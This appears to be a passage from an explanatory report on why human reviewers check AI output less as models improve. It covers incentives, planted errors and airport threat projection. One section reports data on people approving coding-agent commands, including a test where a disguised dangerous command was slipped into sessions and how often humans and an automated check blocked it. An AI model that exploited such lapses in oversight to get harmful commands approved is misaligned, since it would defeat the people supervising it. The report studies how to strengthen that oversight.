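A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. The recruiter can accept the likelier answer without checking, or check, which reveals the right answer for certain but takes effort that reduces the payoff by C. Checking therefore yields 1 − C, so it is worthwhile only when the posterior probability of either answer lies between C and 1 − C. At C = 0.2, the recruiter accepts an answer without checking whenever the machine's score makes it more than 80% likely.

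The pair makes a mistake only when a good candidate gets a very low score or a bad one gets a very high score. With r = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a − 1)), the lower cut-off is s = r/(1 + r), and the pair's error rate is sᵃ. The table gives the results for C = 0.2. Its last column assumes that effort gives the right answer 90% of the time instead of always. This makes effort less worthwhile, so the recruiter checks only when the posterior is between 30% and 70%.

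| Precision a | Machine alone | Cases checked, if effort is perfect | Pair, if effort is perfect | Pair, if effort is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 90% | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60% | 96.0% | 87.0% |
| 2.5 | 82.3% | 39% | 95.7% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 98.8% | 97.9% |

With perfect effort, improving the machine's accuracy from 64.6% to 82.3% lowers the accuracy of the person and machine together by almost three percentage points. Their combined accuracy recovers only as the machine becomes so accurate that people hardly need to check it.

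This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort gives perfect answers. Under that assumption, a recruiter with a useless machine checks everything and is always right, so advice that is good but imperfect can only do harm. A recruiter who underestimates the machine also makes better decisions, because they check more. Dell'Acqua adopts the assumption for simplicity and notes that a more realistic version would give a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one. The last column shows this J shape for a recruiter who is right 90% of the time without the machine. A machine that is about 70% accurate lowers the pair's accuracy to about 86%, but further improvements raise it, and the pair beats the unaided recruiter once the machine is right about 83% of the time.

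The pair's accuracy also doesn't include the effort the recruiter saves. If each case checked counts as a loss of 0.2, the score of the pair with perfect effort rises at every step, from 0.81 at a = 1.5 to 0.98 at a = 5. The weaker machine is preferable only to those who mind errors more, relative to effort, than the recruiter does. Most organizations that require a review do, and so do the people their decisions affect.

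Less checking does not have to mean more undetected errors, even when reviewers act purely in their own interest. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to check, with each extra bit of effort revealing fewer errors than the last. With the payoffs from the paper's illustration, a worker of middling ability detects 44% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, 21% if it is wrong 10% of the time, and none if it is wrong 6% of the time. Undetected errors per 1,000 cases fall from 112 to 79 to 60, even though the worker checks less each time and eventually stops checking.

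Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can leave an institution worse off because people suddenly change how they work. A small improvement can lead a worker to switch from doing the task by hand to handing it over entirely, because this saves the worker effort while the institution bears more of the loss from a failure. An organization that watches only for a gradual decline in checking could miss this switch.

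### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They were told to choose candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

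Recruiters were randomly assigned to get no advice or advice that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, and the instructions stated the accuracy. They all judged four applications alone and then eight with any advice they were assigned, and learned after each one whether they were right. Only the 32 applications that followed counted. For each kind of advice, the table shows the average without advice plus the estimated effect of that advice. It excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

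| Advice | Followed it | Correct decisions | Accuracy on a ten-point scale | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| 100% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% advice made more correct decisions than those with the 85% advice, but the gap is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence that they did better is stronger on the ten-point scale, which also rewards recruiters for being confident when right and unsure when wrong (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). The clearest difference is that recruiters with the weaker advice spent about 60% longer on each application, although they did not open significantly more of its sections.

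Retellings often make the result more dramatic than it was. In the book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the passage and compares it with the figures. Recruiters with the 85% advice were right slightly more often than those without advice, though chance could explain that gap too. Those with perfect advice did best by a wide margin. The lead that recruiters with the weaker advice had over those without advice did not grow. It was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, although the paper's abstract and many retellings say these recruiters improved as they learned to work with the advice.

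The figures also suggest, roughly, that recruiters given advice that was 75% accurate corrected about 95% of its errors and rejected about 31% of its correct recommendations. With advice that was 85% accurate, they corrected about 52% of the errors and rejected about 22% of the correct recommendations. It is hard to believe that people who get 72% right on their own caught 95% of the errors, so these estimates are approximate at best. They are consistent with people checking good advice less, but they also suggest that recruiters with the 85% advice rejected more than twice as many correct recommendations as they corrected wrong ones.

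Collins therefore objects to the conclusion that recruiters need to be kept attentive. If they had accepted the 85%-accurate advice every time without checking it, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%.

Another objection is that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the others read "well" and "some mistakes". This difference in wording alone could have produced the effect. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the gap in accuracy again, but thinks it more likely to find the gap in time.

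No replication of Dell'Acqua's experiment seems to have appeared. The experiment remains good evidence that people spend less time when they expect better advice, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. The gain from weaker advice also came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so reviewers' ability to improve on the advice may matter as much as whether they check it.

### What it costs to keep people checking

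If reviewers put in less effort when errors are rare, their employer could pay them to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this incentive becomes more expensive as the model improves, and they call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose checking a claim properly takes a reviewer effort worth $1 and catches any error. The insurer can see whether the claim ends up right but can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct claim. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to justify the effort. The figures below assume that an undetected error costs the insurer $200.

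| Model error rate | Value of a check to the insurer | Bonus needed per correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $10 |
| 1% | $2 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $0.20 | $1,000 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check is worth $2 and costs $1 of effort, so it should be done, but no insurer would pay $100 for it. At 0.1%, the check isn't worth the effort, so the insurer loses nothing by skipping it. The paradox therefore matters most between these extremes, where errors are rare but still expensive enough to justify a careful check.

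Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a firm might rationally respond. It can delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show how general the problem is. Their reviewer detects a share q(e) of the model's errors by making an effort e. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer simply wants the most money for the least effort, keeping effort above a fixed level requires an average payment of at least

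constant / p.

Halving the model's error rate then doubles the minimum payment, as in the insurance example.

The problem remains under more elaborate schemes, such as checking only a random sample, paying a large prize for a perfect record, or comparing reviewers with one another. As long as pay depends only on whether outputs are correct, and more correct outputs never reduce it, the average payment must grow without limit as p approaches zero, because a careful reviewer's work looks almost the same as a careless one's when the model rarely makes mistakes. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the average payment must be at least a constant times log(1/p). This bound rises much more slowly, only tripling when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but it is a minimum, and the true cost may be higher.

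The theorems assume that pay can't be negative. In the example with a 1% error rate, an insurer could in principle offer the $100 bonus and deduct $99 for every claim handled. A careful reviewer would then earn $1 per claim, just enough to cover their effort, while a careless one would earn nothing on average. Few people would accept a job in which a single overlooked error costs them $99, and labor law may forbid such an arrangement.

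They also leave out professional pride, fear of blame and concern for the people affected, which keep many reviewers careful without a bonus. And they apply only when pay depends on the accuracy of ordinary outputs. Yin and colleagues avoid this result by paying reviewers to catch planted errors, whose number doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

Other economic models reach similar conclusions through different mechanisms. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work costs a person $8 of effort and always succeeds, while casual work costs $5 and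 succeeds 80% of the time. A firm that pays only for success must offer $15 to make the extra $3 of effort worthwhile. If AI lowers the two costs to $7 and $2, the difference grows to $5 and the firm must offer $25. The firm may then prefer to accept casual work at low pay.

An organization that requires a minimum catch rate may need a larger review budget to maintain that rate each time the model improves.

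### Rare errors are also harder to notice

Reviewers can miss rare errors even when they try to find them. People who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with simulated baggage screening in which observers' miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

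The effect also occurs among professionals at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that specialists who read breast X-rays missed cancers in ordinary screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers in a test where half did. The specialists knew which was the test, so factors other than prevalence could have contributed. However, they missed more cancers in apparently real patients, with whom one would expect them to be more careful. *The message matters* cites estimates that 20% to 40% of cancers go undetected at first screening, for which low prevalence is one of several explanations.

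People miss more targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. They also become more cautious about reporting a target, which is sensible when most suspicions turn out to be wrong. In the X-ray study, false alarms fell slightly as misses rose, though chance could explain the fall. Someone reviewing a very accurate model may likewise wrongly override it less often but also catch fewer errors.

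When someone checks a model's output, the targets are the model's errors, and a better model makes them rarer. In the baggage experiment, 1,000 bags would contain 500 targets at the higher rate and 10 at the lower one. Even with a miss rate four times as high, observers would miss only about a twelfth as many targets at the lower rate. If reviewing a model's output works the same way, the low-prevalence effect lowers the catch rate, but not by nearly enough to cancel out the benefit of a better model. However, these experiments involve searching images for objects, and people who check a model also see its answer, which may make them even less suspicious.

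### What happens to reviewers' skills

Someone who seldom has to correct a model may also lose the ability to do so. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill when it does the work for them. The rarer the failures, the more cases they must work on themselves to stay in practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) states the result as a formula for the minimum share of cases that people must work on:

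h_min = γ / (φπ + γ).

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast their skill fades. (This h is unrelated to the wrong-override rate.) If φ is ten times γ, people must work on a third of all cases when the AI fails 20% of the time, two thirds when it fails 5%, and 91% when it fails 1%. The share rises as the AI fails less often, unless checking a correct output teaches people exactly as much as diagnosing a failure.

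Direct evidence is scarce and comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. Before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

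The drop is large, but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random. The patients may have differed, or detection may have changed with the season.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

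| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Neither group did significantly worse after its removal than before they had used it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall. The trial also has little data on some of the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

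In most review systems, reviewers keep working with the model, so the Polish situation is the relevant one. If their skills do fade, the loss matters most on the cases the model misses and when the model breaks down and they have to work without it.

### How people approve coding agents' requests

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, provide the most data on how people behave when a system is usually right. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of requests when Anthropic introduced an automated check as an alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude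 Code* puts the rate at 97% by August 2026, when the company made that check the default for most users.

As with overridden alerts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be harmless. The rise from 93% could also mean that the agent now makes better requests.

In a controlled test, researchers slipped a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Hyrax, a software website, reports that 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its users can do without manual approval, and paid testers may care less about the damage than people working on their own code. Even so, such a low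 rate suggests that people often don't read what they approve.

The catch rate fell within a single session while the agent stayed the same, so the test does not show that people check less because the agent has become more accurate. The drop suggests habit or tiredness. Long runs of harmless requests probably contribute to both, and a better agent produces longer runs.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Reading a plan takes a few minutes and can save hours of misdirected work, whereas the next command is almost certainly fine. People seem to put their effort where it is likely to change something, much as the economic models predict.

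People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises the company's data on Claude Code users. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Counting approvals would miss this kind of oversight, and the data don't show whether it catches more errors.

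Interviews suggest that some of the decline in checking is deliberate. Some users of AI agents interviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how much they checked based on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". It is unclear how long this renewed care lasts. If it fades within days, a model that fails once a month will have inattentive reviewers most of the time.

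### Whether to drop the review

If reviewers stop catching errors, the simplest option may be to use a sufficiently accurate model without them. In the recruiter experiment, the 85% accurate advice alone would have beaten every group except perhaps the one with perfect advice, which matched it. Alex Moehring describes further support from a study of several hundred radiologists in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The AI outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without. Moehring suggests leaving the harder cases to people, through a referral system like the one for fact-checking.

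People may not add much on the harder cases, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low. AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. People might have contributed more if they had answered before seeing the AI's answers.

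In the example at the start, dropping the review makes no difference for the model with 50 errors, because reviewers catch none of them. For the model with 100 errors, it would raise the final number of errors from 80 to 100. Reviewers check 1,000 cases to remove those 20 errors, or 50 cases per error. That is too much work for misfiled invoices but worthwhile for missed cancers. The organization could also try to restore the old catch rate of 60%, which would leave 40 errors with the 100-error model and 20 with the 50-error model. Both are lower than any final error count in the table. A low catch rate can therefore be a reason to either improve the review or drop it, depending on how much money and effort the improvement would take.

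In some tasks, removing people makes the results worse. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. Teams of people who did the work with AI's help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without AI. Newer models may change that ranking, so an organization needs to run a similar comparison with the model it intends to use.

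The case for dropping the review also depends on how reliable the model's accuracy figure is. The recruiters' AI was 85% accurate on the same kind of application they were judging. In ordinary use, the cases can change after the test, and reviewers are often the first to notice. An average can also hide a rare disaster, such as one command in thousands that deletes a company's database. Anthropic replaced the person who approves each of a coding agent's commands with an automated check, which still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

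An organization that drops routine review should therefore have people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 errors, enough to notice if the error rate doubles. Judging the sample would also keep people in practice, and they couldn't get through it by simply agreeing with the model.

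## Deliberate errors and other ways to keep reviewers checking

An organization that keeps its reviewers has several ways to make them check properly. It can give them a less accurate model, so that they find errors more often. It can deliberately insert wrong outputs and remove them afterwards. It can also change when reviewers see the model's advice, what it pays them for, or which cases the model handles poorly.

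| Option | What to specify | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate model | A minimum error rate for the model | More errors to catch | Reviewers miss too many of the extra errors |
| Planted errors | Share planted, realism, deadline for removal | Extra cases to judge | Reviewers recognise the planted errors, or one stays in the system |
| Judgement before advice | Which cases, and a record that the judgement came first | The time of a full unaided judgement | Reviewers enter a hasty first answer |
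| Advice on some cases only | Share of cases without advice, and how to choose them | Lost benefit of the advice | Reviewers treat the presence of advice as a sign that it is safe |
| Model strong on some kinds of case and openly weak on others | An error limit for each kind, and a rule for telling them apart | More checking of the weak kinds | The boundary moves, or reviewers can't see it |

### Lowering accuracy everywhere

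Suppose a model gets 10 of 1,000 insurance claims wrong, and its reviewers catch only 20% of the errors because errors are so rare. The insurer could switch to a model that makes 60 errors, or keep the accurate model and mix in 50 extra claims with planted errors. Suppose the catch rate rises to 60% either way.

| | Wrong outputs shown | Missed by reviewers | Errors in the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
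| Accurate model | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Less accurate model | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Accurate model with 50 planted errors | 60 | 24 | 4 |

The less accurate model triples the number of final errors, from eight to 24, even though reviewers catch three times the share of the model's errors that they did before. They would have to catch about 87% to get back to eight. With planted errors, reviewers also miss 24 wrong outputs, but 20 of those are planted, and the insurer knows where they are and can discard them. Nobody knows where the less accurate model's extra errors are, so the insurer can't remove the ones reviewers miss or tell reviewers what they overlooked.

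Either method can backfire if reviewers become too suspicious. In this example, planting errors removes four real ones from the final result. If it also raised the wrong-override rate by half a percentage point, reviewers would wrongly change about five of the 990 correct outputs, which would cancel the gain. An organization that plants errors therefore has to track wrong overrides as well as catches.

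Using a less accurate model is usually the worst way to keep reviewers alert, though it can be the right choice for other reasons, such as finding more of the items sought. In the recruiter experiment, the better AI also came with a more flattering description. Collins suggests giving the better AI the modest description, which might keep reviewers alert without making anything less accurate, though nobody seems to have tested this. An organization could do it honestly by showing reviewers some of the model's recent mistakes.

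### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues avoid the rising cost of accuracy-based pay by paying for planted errors, which they call sentinel tasks. The scheme works as follows:

1. The organization picks a share ρ of cases at random to carry a planted error. It already knows the right answers to these cases.
2. On these cases the system shows a wrong output. On all others it shows the model's usual output.
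3. The reviewer knows ρ and the size of the bonus, but not which cases are planted, and decides how much effort e to make.
4. The reviewer earns a bonus b for each planted error they correct.

Let q(e) be the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects at effort e, c(e) the cost of that effort to them, and μ(b) the value they place on the bonus. Their expected gain per case is ρ·μ(b)·q(e) − c(e). They will increase their effort until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

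ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e).

Here q′ and c′ are the rates at which the catch rate and the cost rise with effort. The model's error rate p does not appear, so a better model does not weaken the incentive.

In the simplest case, effort runs from 0 to 1, q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and μ(b) = b, so the condition becomes e = ρb. If the organization plants errors in 5% of cases and sets a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 and the reviewer corrects half of all wrong outputs. If it instead pays a reward R for every correct output, effort is only pR, and it has to raise R to maintain the same effort as the model improves.

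| Model error rate | Reward per correct output for effort 0.5 | Average reward per case | Average bonus per case with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

Planting errors in 1% of cases with a bonus of 50 would produce the same effort from reviewers in this example. But many people dislike gambles and would value a rare large bonus less than frequent small ones. Yin and colleagues also work out the best bonus for a fixed share of planted errors when the aim is to estimate an average from the reviewed cases as cheaply as possible. Under the same simple assumptions, the bonuses should total as much as the reviewers' fixed pay, so a bonus of 10 on 5% of cases is right if the fixed pay is 0.25 per case.

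The theory assumes that reviewers accept an output unless they find an error in it, so it leaves out wrong overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct output. But if every claim is either valid or invalid, a real reviewer could reverse every output without reading it, correct all the planted errors and collect every bonus. The organization therefore also needs to include cases whose outputs it knows are correct, and to cut the bonus of anyone who changes those outputs.

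Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Their effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. If they put this probability at 4% instead of 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can identify every planted error before making any effort, they have no reason to check the rest. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend reusing real mistakes that the model made in the past and people later corrected. These look like any other error, but the supply is limited. Altering correct outputs is easier on a large scale, but the alterations have to resemble the model's own mistakes. A changed number, for instance, must be far enough off to count as wrong without being obvious at a glance. Realism matters less when errors are hard to find but easy to fix, as in proofreading, because the reviewer still has to read the whole text to find the planted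 one.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey data about approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 US election, and on data about proteins. It cost about 80% less on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data than the methods they compared it with, for the same statistical precision. It still did better than those methods when reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the formula predicts. But all the reviewers were simulated, so the results show that the scheme saves money if people respond to bonuses roughly as the formula assumes, not that people do respond that way.

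### Fictional threats in airport baggage

The longest practical experience with planting comes from airport security. Screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of baggage, but real ones hardly ever appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds stored images of these items to the X-rays of some bags. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to radar monitoring and industrial inspection, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

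*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software projects a fictional threat onto the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the same image again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. When a screener misses a fictional threat, a message appears after a set time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. In the European Union, screeners who find too few fictional threats must retrain, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their results.

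Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fictional threats. The hit rate on fictional threats also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before.

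These results don't show whether fictional threats make screeners more careful, because every screener in Buser's study worked with them. Maguire and Dunn wrote an early test plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to answer that question. The evidence for a benefit comes mainly from laboratory studies of the low-prevalence effect, but the airport added threats to only 2.9% of images, which is still rare by the standards of those experiments.

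Some of the images are also unconvincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for such oddities instead of threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing threats in bags more often but keeping some in trays, so that screeners don't stop looking there.

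Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fictional threats may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when they learn that a suspicious item in it is not a test. They therefore recommend frequent covert tests with real items as well.

The best-known failure happened at Atlanta's main airport in April 2006. A screener responded correctly to what looked like an explosive, but the software did not indicate that it was a test, and the organization lost track of the error it had planted. Schneier (2006) recounts in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that staff searched the bags by hand, found nothing and evacuated the airport. Security checkpoints closed for two hours and at least 120 flights were affected, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

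### Requirements for planting

An insurer that wants to plant errors among its claims could write:

1. Between 2% and 5% of the claims each reviewer sees contain a planted error.
2. At least half of the planted errors are real past mistakes of the model. All kinds of claim contain some.
3. Planted errors appear only in copies of closed claims, which the payment system cannot act on.
4. The software tells the reviewer about each planted error within a minute of their decision.
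5. Reviewers know the planted share, the bonus and how the results affect them.
6. If the software cannot account for every planted error in a batch, no decision in that batch takes effect.

The numbers are illustrative and depend on the task. The upper limit on the rate controls the workload. If 5% of the claims reviewers see are planted, they have to judge about 526 extra claims for every 10,000 live ones. The stock of planted errors also needs updating. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, and an insurer could use a similar threshold.

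It is safer to plant errors in closed claims than in live ones. The insurer knows the right answer to a closed claim, whereas changing the output on a live one might accidentally correct a mistake. And if a reviewer misses an error planted in a closed claim, it can't lead to a wrong payment.

If an organization plants errors in live cases, it must remove each one and have the reviewer judge the case again with the model's real output, as airports do, because wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A hospital that planted such suggestions and failed to remove them could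 cause the mistakes its review is meant to prevent.

The requirement should therefore ban planting errors wherever the organization can't guarantee that they will be removed before they have any effect. The ban covers outputs that take effect immediately, as in a self-driving car or a drug pump, and outputs that other people can see before the reviewer has finished, as in a shared patient record.

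### Objections to planting

Planting errors is a form of deception, and reviewers may resent it. But they can know that errors are planted, how often and with what consequences, without knowing which cases contain them. The bonus scheme depends on this, because a bonus can't motivate reviewers who don't know about it. Reviewers should also know the model's own error rate. If they mistake planted errors for the model's, they may think the model is worse than it is and override too many correct outputs. The people affected by the decisions, such as patients, haven't agreed to any test, which is another reason to keep planted errors out of live cases.

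Planting also takes up reviewers' time with cases that need no decision. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model's errors do. In the example with a 5% planted share, the bonuses come to about 0.26 per live case, and reviewers catch half of the model's errors. If they would otherwise catch none, the bonuses alone are worth paying only if an undetected error costs more than about 53 at a model error rate of 1%, or 526 at 0.1%. With planting, the bonuses needed to keep reviewers checking stay the same as the model improves, but each check becomes less valuable, so at some point the organization does better to drop routine review.

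Another objection is that the vigilance is artificial. Reviewers might get better at finding planted errors but not real ones, and they may stop checking when the planting stops. The organization can test for the first problem by having other people recheck a sample of ordinary cases, then comparing the reviewers' catch rates for real and planted errors. The second problem is real. The formula gives zero effort when ρ is zero, so planting has to continue for as long as the review does. But reviewers rarely stay vigilant without planted errors. *The Institutional Window* concludes from its model of skill loss that a firm with a reliable AI has to create the engagement that the work no longer provides.

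### Judgement before advice

An organization can make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's output, so that their initial judgement can't simply agree with it. Reviewers then see the output and can revise. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt quick acceptance.

The evidence for cognitive forcing functions, such as making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, is mixed. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which deciding first reduced overreliance on AI, but people preferred and trusted designs that did not require it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that forcing functions have worked more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed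 to reduce the influence of biased or mistaken recommendations. The designs helped least among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. In AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that the most promising design did not improve accuracy uniformly once the analysis allowed for differences between participants.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 doctors worked through difficult cases based on real patients. One group could use an AI from the start. The other first answered alone, with the usual reference works, and then saw the AI's analysis.

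| | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first and then revised | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |

The three-point gap between the last two could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group. When the AI is that good, a design that makes people rely on it less does little to raise scores on average. The reason to have reviewers judge first is to help them catch the AI's mistakes, and the trial did not test separately whether it does.

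Answering first added about a minute to the roughly ten and a half minutes doctors spent on each case. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. The increase would be much larger for reviewers who normally glance at an output for a few seconds, because they would have to do the whole task themselves.

The model must not see the reviewer's answer either, because a second opinion biased towards the first is less likely to expose a mistake. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest that those answers still influenced it.

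### Advice on only some cases

To save time, an organization can have reviewers judge a random share of cases without the model's advice. If reviewers get 8% of claims wrong alone and 3% wrong with the model, withholding advice on a tenth of the claims raises the final error rate to 3.5%. Showing reviewers the model's output after they have answered can reverse some of this increase.

If advice appears only when the model is confident, reviewers may take its presence as a sign that they can stop thinking. People in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made less effort on cases where the model was confident. An organization that can't automate those cases should withhold advice on some of them at random. Withholding it on a small share keeps reviewers from relying on advice every time, but *The Institutional Window* calculates that reviewers with a reliable model would need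 to work without advice on a far larger share to keep up their skills.

### Paying for independent answers

The threshold that Bansal and colleagues derived for accepting advice, a − k/(1 + β), also shows how pay can discourage checking. Because effort has a cost, k, people accept some advice that is less reliable than their own accuracy, a. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add a bonus θ for solving a case alone and getting it right. The threshold becomes

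a + (aθ − k)/(1 + β).

A bonus of θ = k/a cancels the effect of effort. For someone who is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), with k = 0.5 and a loss of β = 1 for a mistake, a bonus of 0.625 raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.80.

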